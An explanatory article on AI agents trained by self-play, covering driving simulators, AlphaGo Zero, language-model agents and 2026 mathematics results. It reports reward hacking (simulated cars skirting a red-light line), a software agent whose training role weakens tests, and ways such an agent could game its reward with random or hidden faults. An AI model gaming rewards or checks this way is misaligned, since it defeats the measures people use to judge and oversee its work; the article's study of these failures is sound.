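# AI agents that learn to cooperate and outperform people without human instruction, and why they are hard to oversee

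## What does it mean for AI agents to act without direct human instruction?

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses actions and pursues a goal over many steps. Some agents learn by trial and error among copies of themselves, and can learn to cooperate in ways their makers never specified. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without any recordings of human driving. In 63 tests, they then put two cars on a collision course at an intersection or roundabout, and no pair crashed. One car always gave way, although the training did not reward this. In 59% of the tests, the car that gave way was the one on the main road, which had priority under traffic law.

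A car's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In Tartu the policy is a neural network with about 638,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Ten times per simulated second, the network takes in nearby objects, the road layout and the next waypoint on the route, and outputs one of seven accelerations and one of thirteen steering angles. *Reward* is the number that training tries to increase. A car gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses up to 1 + 0.1v for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. A crash at 10 metres per second can therefore lose the car 2, as much as it gains from eight waypoints.

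*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error: the policy starts out more or less random, and an algorithm keeps adjusting it so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give the standard formal version. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

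r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Because the sum runs over the future, a car can learn to brake. Braking earns nothing at that moment, but it keeps the car clear of the collision penalty and on the road to its next waypoints.

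The other drivers come from *self-play*. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Up to 32 cars share each small patch of Tartu, all running on the same network. They weight the reward terms differently, so some put avoiding collisions above everything else and others largely ignore them. Since several agents learn in one environment, this is also *multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The Tartu group followed the example of Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in Gigaflow, with up to 150 road users at a time. The cars began to merge one from each lane in turn and to work their way out of gridlock.

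A *language-model agent* is instead built around a large language model, a network that learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a code editor so that it can act over many steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models, operate in an environment and take actions there. This definition covers both language-model agents and the cars.

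### What people still supply

"Without human instruction" is ambiguous, because people can give an agent at least four kinds of input and can withhold any of them separately.

*Examples to imitate* are records of people doing the task. The Tartu cars had none, and this shows in how they drive around others. The 63 peaceful meetings were all between two cars with the same policy. Sisask and colleagues also watched 117 stop-sign violations on CARLA, a public driving benchmark where ordinary scripted traffic surrounds the car. In 14% of them, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains that pure self-play can produce "alien driving conventions". A convention is a shared way of acting that works because the others follow it too. The paper's remedy was to add 30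 minutes of human driving to the self-play, about 1/2,500 of what comparable imitation methods use. So "no human examples" is one end of a scale, and adding even a little human data can matter a good deal.

An agent's *goal or reward*, set in training or by a user, defines what it should achieve. *Step-by-step instructions* tell it how to do so, for example, to turn left or open a particular file. Self-play agents receive no such instructions. A language-model agent may get a detailed plan or a single sentence.

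*Supervision during the work* varies more between products than any other input. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help, while an observer mostly watches. They argue that developers choose the level of autonomy, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. For example, a very capable agent can be designed to ask before every action, and one that can only do arithmetic can be left to run unsupervised all day. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from capability, and adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "user" may itself be an AI agent, so an agent can be supervised at every step without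 having a human supervisor.

The table shows how the four inputs apply to three systems: a Go program such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself; a team of game-playing agents such as those OpenAI trained at hide-and-seek; and a language-model agent working on a long task.

| Human input | Go program trained by self-play | Team of game-playing agents | Language-model agent on a long task |
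|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | None | None in hide-and-seek; some other game agents start from human play | A great many, in the text the model learned from |
| Goal or reward | Yes: win under the rules of Go | Yes: a team score that the designers define | Yes: the user's request, on top of the rewards used in training |
| Step-by-step instructions | None | None | Optional, often few |
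| Supervision during the work | None within a game | None within a game | From approval of every action to almost none, as the developer decides |

Only the row for the goal has a "yes" in every column. Even when nobody directs an agent's actions, people choose its goal, reward and environment, and those choices strongly affect how it behaves. The reward in Tartu has eight terms, including a penalty for harsh acceleration and a small bonus for keeping near the middle of the lane. The environment took just as much work. In early runs the cars went round sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until Sisask and colleagues limited tyre friction. Their map also didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so they chose not to penalise crossing either line, and the cars learned to stop at stop signs only when another vehicle was coming.

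A reward that people choose can also lead to behaviour they never wanted. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward if it crosses the line while the light is red. The designers did not extend the line across the oncoming lane. Without being told to, some cars learned to pull into oncoming traffic, drive round the end of the line and enter the junction on red with no penalty. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations that the researchers inspected on CARLA. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators define running a light differently.

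### "Emergent" and "superhuman"

Both words turn up constantly in writing about such agents, usually with more attached to them than they can carry.

*Emergent behaviour* here means behaviour that arises from training or interaction without anyone having programmed or directly rewarded it. Giving way in Tartu is emergent in this sense, but keeping to the middle of the lane is not, because a reward term directly rewards it. The collision penalty obviously has something to do with why the cars yield, so how far removed from the reward a behaviour must be to count as emergent is a matter of judgement.

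Other writers use the word "emergence" differently. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that no single definition is generally accepted, and complain that papers on language models mostly use the term for sudden jumps in ability. Their example is three-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 1% in a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Later work found that some of these jumps become smooth curves when success is measured more finely. Krakauer and colleagues require a new and simpler description of the whole system that still predicts what it will do, whether or not the ability appeared suddenly. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the flow of water without following each molecule. The term is also common in many other fields, including sociology, biology and systems engineering, and *Classifying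 Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that emergence is often linked to the observer's surprise. One problem with defining emergence by surprise is that a behaviour stops being emergent once people get used to it.

None of these definitions involves intention or consciousness. Krakauer and colleagues offer quartz as a clear case of a collective property that no one designed. Its atoms together produce a voltage under pressure, but the crystal has no intention of doing so. Whether a particular agent has anything worth calling an intention is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

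In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that new goals or capabilities can arise when people combine individually harmless systems, and that developers still test their systems in isolation. Such tests could easily miss behaviour like that of July 2026, when 1,200 isolated OpenAI agents began to work together.

*Superhuman* performance means better results than the best humans achieve on a defined task, so any claim of it needs to name both the task and the humans. On one well-known scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), only systems that outperform 100% of humans count as superhuman. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, is in that category, while AlphaGo is one level lower, among systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. However, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin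 and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls AlphaGo superhuman in its domain.

Under both classifications, mastery of Go is not evidence of general ability. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman at virtually every task people care about, and explicitly exclude AlphaGo. They add that current AI models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough to match a typical person across the full range of tasks. The results they refer to go well beyond games and include a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check.

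An agent can also be superhuman without showing emergent behavior, or the reverse. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but engineers designed every function in it. The Tartu cars show emergent yielding but drive poorly. On CARLA's test routes, the better of the two Tartu policies scored 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93.

### Conflict, common interest and mixed motives

Whether agents have reason to cooperate depends on how their rewards relate. Game theorists call a situation a *game* if each participant's result depends on what the others do, and Du and colleagues sort games by their rewards. In *pure conflict* the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss, as in Go. In games of *common interest* all agents receive the same reward, like warehouse robots that share a reward for each completed order. In a *mixed-motive game* each agent has its own reward,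 and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as in traffic, where every driver wants to get through first but none wants a crash. A game can also combine these types, as when two teams in a match are in pure conflict but the members of each team share an interest.

Go and chess made self-play famous, but they are not typical games, because they are pure conflict and leave no room for cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that the vast majority of games in a standard taxonomy involve common interest or mixed motives, and that earlier research had leaned towards pure conflict.

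The best-known mixed-motive game is the *prisoner's dilemma*. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each must choose between staying silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and informing on the other, which counts as defecting. In points, where more is better, the payoffs are usually these, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
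| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B cooperates with probability p. A then expects 3p points from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 from defecting. The difference is p + 1, so A gains at least one point by defecting, whatever the value of p. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Du and colleagues use the term *social dilemma* for this kind of conflict between what is rational for each agent and what is good for all. If anything, reinforcement learning makes the problem worse in a single round between strangers, because each agent tries both actions, finds that defecting scores higher, and defects more often.

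The junction in Tartu is also a mixed-motive game, but an easier one than the prisoner's dilemma. If the other car keeps going, the best response is to brake, because a short wait is far better than a crash. A policy that maximises only its own reward will therefore give way, and the only open question is which car does so. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does. The 63 meetings without a collision are good evidence that self-play can coordinate agents that all benefit from avoiding the same disaster, but rather weak evidence that it would make them cooperate when doing so lowers their own reward.

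## How do agents become better than people without human examples?

Go, a game of pure conflict, offers the simplest case of an agent that learns to outplay people without copying them. The first AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, still relied on human examples, as one of its networks learned to predict the moves of human experts before improving through self-play. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. DeepMind then dropped the human games because, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero*, human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, had the rules of Go and started with random moves.

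### AlphaGo Zero, one move at a time

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single neural network that takes the board and its recent history as input. It outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which estimates who will win. In training, v is measured on a scale from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to +1, a certain win. In an untrained network, both outputs are noise.

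Before each move the program runs a *tree search*, which looks ahead by trying out possible continuations. For every move in the tree it keeps a visit count N and an average value Q of the positions found beyond that move. Each simulation moves down the tree by taking the move with the highest Q + U, where U is proportional to p/(1 + N). The search therefore favors moves that have turned out well so far, and moves that it has hardly tried but to which the network gives a high probability. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the visit counts into a second set of move probabilities, π, and picks its move from those. π is usually much better than p, because the network produces p without looking ahead.

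When the game ends, the rules settle the winner. The program labels every position with z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network misjudged the winner. In the second term, π·log p is the sum, over all moves, of each move's π multiplied by the logarithm of its p. This term is smallest when p equals π. The third is a regularisation term, where θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. It discourages large values of θ, with a strength set by the small constant c, so that the network does not merely memorise its games.

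In an example update with invented numbers, a position has three sensible moves, the network gives v = 0.2, and the player goes on to win, so z = 1.

| Move | p before | Visits in the search | π | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.490 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,000 | 0.625 | 0.311 |
| C | 0.20 | 200 | 0.125 | 0.199 |

The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is 0.25 × 0.693 + 0.625 × 1.204 + 0.125 × 1.609 = 1.13. Leaving out regularisation, the loss is 1.77. Training moves each output a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. For v that direction is 2(z − v) = 1.6, and for the raw score behind each move's probability it is π − p, which is −0.25 for A, +0.325 for B and −0.075 for C. With a step size of 0.1, v rises to 0.36, the probabilities change to those in the last column, and the loss falls to 1.52. (In the real program the step changes the weights inside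 the network, and it averages over 2,048 positions at a time.)

If the player had lost, v would have dropped to −0.04, but the move probabilities would have shifted towards B by the same amount. The result of a game affects the network's choice of moves only indirectly. It trains the network to judge positions, better judgement makes the next search stronger, and the network then learns to imitate the better moves that search finds.

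AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, or about 19 a second. A person who played three games a day for fifty years would play about 55,000, which the program did in under an hour. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the original match, using four of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

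A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used almost the same algorithm, plus human data and hand-made input features, and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 and Master 4,858. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network reached only 3,055, slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui, so more than 2,000 points of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from looking ahead during the game.

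Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as the self-taught one to predict expert moves in a large collection of human Go games. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did and was the stronger player at first, but within 24 hours the self-taught player was beating it. The self-taught program rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. It learned "ladders", long chains of forced captures, very late, although human beginners meet them early.

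### Why the method works, and how far it carried over

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied nearly the same method to two more games, starting from random play in each. The resulting program, AlphaZero, passed the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after two, although thousands of chips were generating its games. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. AlphaZero beat Stockfish even though it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

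Critics objected that Stockfish had played with little memory and a fixed minute per move. In a 1,000-game rematch that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess and shogi programs had relied on knowledge specific to their game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

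An agent that plays against copies of itself can become better than people partly because its opponent improves as it does. A beginner who plays only world champions loses every game and learns little from the results. In information theory, the result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits. Copies of the same program are evenly matched at every level, from random play to far beyond any human, so their games stay informative without anyone choosing suitable opponents.

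Self-play can still fail. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains against its latest habit can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. Silver and colleagues saw steady progress instead of the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect. Self-play also tests a program only on positions that come up in its own games, and people have since beaten superhuman Go programs by playing in strange ways that fell outside that range.

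Agents also need a reliable way to check whether they succeeded. The rules of Go determine exactly who won, applying them takes very little computation, and clever play can't make a lost position count as a win. This let AlphaGo Zero learn from millions of games without a person judging any of them. Few tasks have such a reliable check. For example, people wrote the reward for the simulated cars in Tartu by hand, and some of the cars found a way around the red lights.

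### From final scores to checked answers

The answer to a sum is either right or wrong, and a computer program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas an essay has no such clear result. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used mathematics and programming problems to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a large language model that had already learned from trillions of words of text, and gave it the problems without worked solutions. A program checked the final answers, and the model earned reward for correct ones and for putting its reasoning in the required place.

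The model writes several answers to each problem, and training scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes everything in the right answers more likely, including the reasoning that led to them. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

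On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. Its answers became longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps without being shown how. But the comparison with AlphaGo Zero is limited, because R1-Zero had no opponent and its problems came from people.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, removed the human-written problems as well. One model proposes small puzzles about Python programs, such as finding the output for a given input, the input for a given output, or a program that fits some examples. The same model then tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model gets a larger reward for proposing harder puzzles, but none for those it always or never solves. This training raised the average score of a model with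 7 billion parameters by about 10 points across mathematics and coding benchmarks.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun et al., 2026, first released in December 2025) extends the idea from puzzles to real software. The agent is a language model with 32 billion parameters that can run commands and edit files. In one role, it is given a software project, works out how to run the tests, breaks the code by deleting parts of it or undoing old fixes, and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. Automatic checks then confirm, for example, that the tests passed before the change, that enough of them fail after it, and that every altered file contributes to the bug. In the other role, the same model is given the broken project and the missing tests and has to repair the code. Its reward is +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise.

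Much of the design is meant to stop cheating. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the original test files, so the agent gains nothing by editing them. It also erases the project's history, where the agent could otherwise look up the correct code.

The reward for the bug-making role depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
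- 1 − 1.8s if s is in between

With eight attempts, the bug-maker's reward is 0.775 if one succeeds, 0.1 if four succeed and −0.575 if seven succeed. Its best target is a bug that gives each attempt roughly a 20% chance of success. Nearly impossible bugs are a worse target because if each attempt has only a 5% chance, all eight fail about two times in three, and the reward is then −0.8.

Training raised the share of problems the agent solved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 problems. Throughout training, the agent also scored higher than a comparison agent that learned from issue descriptions and tests written or curated by people. The gains from training are much larger than the noise, which the paper estimates at roughly 2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

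Some of the paper's other experiments leave it unclear how much well-matched opponents help. Wei and colleagues tried a simpler reward that ignored s and depended only on whether a bug was valid, and the agent did almost as well. They suspect that s, measured from eight attempts, is too noisy to teach the bug-maker much. However, practice on a fixed stock of bugs from earlier runs worked less well than making new ones, so something about the changing supply does matter. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the agent made trivial one-line changes. The best results came when they told it to remove large pieces of code or to revert past changes.

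None of these three language systems starts from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did.

| System | Network at the start | Source of the practice tasks | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random | Its own games | The rules of Go |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Trained on human text | People | Known answers and program tests |
| Absolute Zero | Trained on human text and code | The model itself | A Python interpreter |
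| Self-play SWE-RL | Trained on human text and code | The model itself, working in real projects | Test suites of those projects |

"Zero" in the later names means that this stage of training added no human examples. Each model had already learned to read, write and program from text and code written by people.

### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

Mathematics suits this kind of training well, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It is also the field where AI moved furthest ahead of people in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from an internal version of its model Astra, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. Finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at the company's prices for a current model. People and the model prepared the manuscripts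 together, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean.

The numbers were much larger by October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model had tackled roughly 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. That is about one family for every eleven problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

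A result in theoretical computer science followed later that month, and few people had expected it. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, and computer scientists had long worked on the assumption that no method could avoid exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that this assumption is false, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. For example, an exponent of √n (not the actual bound) would reduce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ when n is 10,000. The algorithm also counts how many choices satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem.

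An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word) and no human input. Researchers then improved the presentation. The site that hosts the paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated and the level of human understanding as "some parts". OpenAI announced a similar result from its own model at about the same time.

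Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and there is no paper for people to read. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof. Human experts in Lean and number theory still had to make sure that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof checker is as strict as the rules of Go but can't tell whether it has been given the right statement.

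The amount of human guidance varied widely between these results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between OpenAI's single prompts and Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. An earlier attempt on the same hypothesis, from August, falls somewhere in between. According to Anthropic, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each worked on part of the problem. It did not prove the hypothesis but found a new bound on the zeros.

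"No human input" describes only how the model found the 3-SAT algorithm. Of the four inputs from the previous section, the model worked without step-by-step instructions or supervision, but it had been trained on a vast supply of human examples. The mathematics reflects this training. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres quotes from *Quanta*, noted that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Nobody has shown that a network could reach these results starting from only random weights and a proof checker.

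### Can agents do without human data?

The best-known case for moving beyond human data is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation can bring an agent close to human ability in many fields but not far past it, because human data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't yet discovered. They add that developers have used up most of the good text, or soon will. An agent's own experience avoids both problems because it provides new data as long as the agent keeps acting, and that data gets more advanced as the agent improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

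The evidence supports this for pure imitation, since the Go network that only predicted expert moves fell behind within a day. But starting with human data doesn't seem to limit agents that then use reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Master learned from human games and still beat the professionals 60–0, and every mathematical result above, including AlphaProof's, came from a model that had first learned from human writing. So agents seem to need to learn from outcomes to surpass people, but they don't seem to need to do it without human examples, which is untested outside a few well-defined games.

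Wei and colleagues would like to see superintelligent software agents, but they give some of the best reasons to doubt that self-play alone could produce them. They ask what a person could learn with only a Python interpreter, as in Absolute Zero. That person could master every detail of Python but would never discover what the world's actual software contains, because it can't be deduced from the language. Their own agent therefore practises on real software projects, all of which contain human work.

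They also show that the two-role game can go wrong in a way that Go cannot. In a two-player game with a winner and a loser, more self-play should keep bringing the program closer to perfect play, given enough computing power. A bug-maker, however, is rewarded for producing a particular failure rate, and there are easy ways to do that. It could write a test that fails at random, with whatever probability earns the most reward. If the rules forbid that, it could hide a random fault in the program and scramble the code so that the solver cannot find it. A bug-maker with fewer options could settle on one narrow type of problem, such as multiplication, and keep adding digits. In each case it earns the highest reward available while the solver learns nothing useful. The paper recommends keeping the self-play shallow and close to real data, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson from Go.

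The same appendix also argues that agents that learn only from each other may do badly with people. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Agents trained by self-play should learn to accept any offer above zero, since refusing would leave them with nothing, but people often turn down offers they find insulting. Such an agent might therefore offer a person 1 of 100 coins, be refused, and get nothing. These agents could also drift away from English, because many codes serve two cooperating agents better.

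There are small signs of this already. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added several thousand human-readable examples when it trained the released model, R1. The driving agents that learned only from each other needed half an hour of human driving data to lose some of their unhuman habits. In both cases a small amount of data made a large difference, but it had to come from humans.

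Silver and Sutton accept part of this. They write that agents that stop thinking like people may be harder to interpret, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. For goals that no rule can score, they propose rewards built from measurements of the world. The reward for an agent that helps someone get fitter might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, and the person's feedback would adjust the mixture over time. That is a reasonable design, but the feedback is human data too, and it shows whether the agent did what the person wanted, which a heart-rate monitor cannot measure.

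## How does teamwork arise that nobody designed?

In Go each side has one player, so the result of a game is evidence about that player's moves. Agents on a team share a result, and a team may win because one agent played well despite another's mistakes. Training therefore has to solve *credit assignment*, working out which agent's actions led to the reward. It also has to work while teammates are still learning, because a habit that succeeds with them now may fail once they change. Most of the experiments that showed how to do this used games and date from 2018 and 2019.

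### Which agent earned the reward?

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used self-play to train a team of agents called OpenAI Five. A copy of the same network controls each character on the team. Each copy chooses about 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game, so the team takes about 100,000 actions for a single win or loss. Over enough games, good actions turn up more often in wins than in losses, but the difference for any one action is tiny.

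OpenAI made the problem easier with *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for steps that usually lead towards a win. Every hero on the team gets 5 for a win, a hero loses 1 for dying, and a hero gets 0.006 for each unit of gold it collects. OpenAI staff wrote the list of rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game.

These smaller rewards arrive sooner, but many of them go to one hero even when the whole team benefits. OpenAI therefore blended each hero's own reward with the team's average:

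rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is hero i's own reward, ρ̄ is the average reward of all five heroes, and τ, which OpenAI named "team spirit", is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero gets a reward of 5 and the other four get nothing, so the average is 1.

| Team spirit | Hero that earned 5 | Each of the other four | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
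| τ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The total is always 5, but τ changes which actions benefit each hero. Suppose a hero can leave some gold, worth 2 to itself, to a teammate for whom it is worth 4. Its own reward then changes by −2(1 − τ) + 0.4τ, or 2.4τ − 2. The hero loses 2 by leaving the gold when τ is 0 and gains 0.4 when τ is 1. Its reward rises only if τ is above about 0.83.

A high τ also makes it harder for a hero to learn from its reward how well it played. If the five heroes' individual rewards vary independently and equally, a hero's own actions account for 98% of the variance in the reward it receives at τ = 0.3 and 90% at τ = 0.5, but only 20% at τ = 1. At τ = 1, the reward of a beginner still learning to aim would mostly reflect its teammates' luck. OpenAI therefore started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In small-scale tests, τ = 0 worked best at the start, but 0.3 and 0.5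 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later on, but their tests covered only early training.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. The matches used 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules determined what the heroes bought. As the agents improved, they began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams do. Nobody tested whether team spirit caused this, but it is the same kind of trade as the gift of gold, and at τ = 0 the weaker heroes would have lost reward by giving up resources.

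### Teammates that are still learning

Here is an example with invented numbers. A soccer player with the ball scores 30% of the time by dribbling alone. If it passes, it scores 60% of the time when its teammate has run into space, and never when the teammate is chasing the ball too. If the teammate runs into space one time in ten, passing leads to a goal only 6% of the time. The player learns not to pass, so the teammate gains nothing by running into space and doesn't learn to do it. Better opponents can change this. If defenders learn to stop lone dribblers, so that dribbling works only 5% of the time, passing becomes the better choice even with the same poor teammate. The teammate then receives more passes, which makes running into space worthwhile.

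*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) describes something like this in simulated two-a-side soccer. The players, spheres with two arms, could turn, jump, and kick by spinning. They received rewards for goals, for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal, and a penalty for conceding. None of these rewards or penalties involves a teammate, and the reward for moving towards the ball encourages both players on a team to chase it.

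The researchers trained 32 agents at once and drew four at random for each match, so no agent could rely on the habits of one partner. When an agent fell too far behind another, it copied the stronger agent's network and reward weights, with small random changes. The weight on moving towards the ball soon shrank relative to the other reward weights. Teammates first crowded around the ball, then spread out. The total number of passes stayed flat, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance.

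Clearer evidence comes from a staged test in which one player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate stood to its left or right. The researchers ran 100 trials for each side. With the teammate on one side, an early version of the agent completed 0 passes and opponents intercepted the ball 100 times. On the other side, it completed 31 passes and opponents intercepted 90 times. A version with 16 times as much training completed 76 and 56 passes, with 24 and 27 interceptions. It sometimes passed and got the ball straight back, as human soccer players do.

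Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) introduced the method of training a changing population in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III. Teams of two tried to carry the other side's flag back to their own base, on a new random map each game. Each agent saw only what a player would see on the screen, learned independently and could not send messages. The population had 30 agents, and matchmaking favoured partners and opponents of similar skill.

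Credit assignment was even harder here, and agents trained only on the final result learned nothing. Each agent therefore evolved its own reward. The game gives points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Training adjusted how much each event counted for each agent and kept the weightings of agents that won more. After 450,000 games, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two strong human players. Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and won only a quarter of their games.

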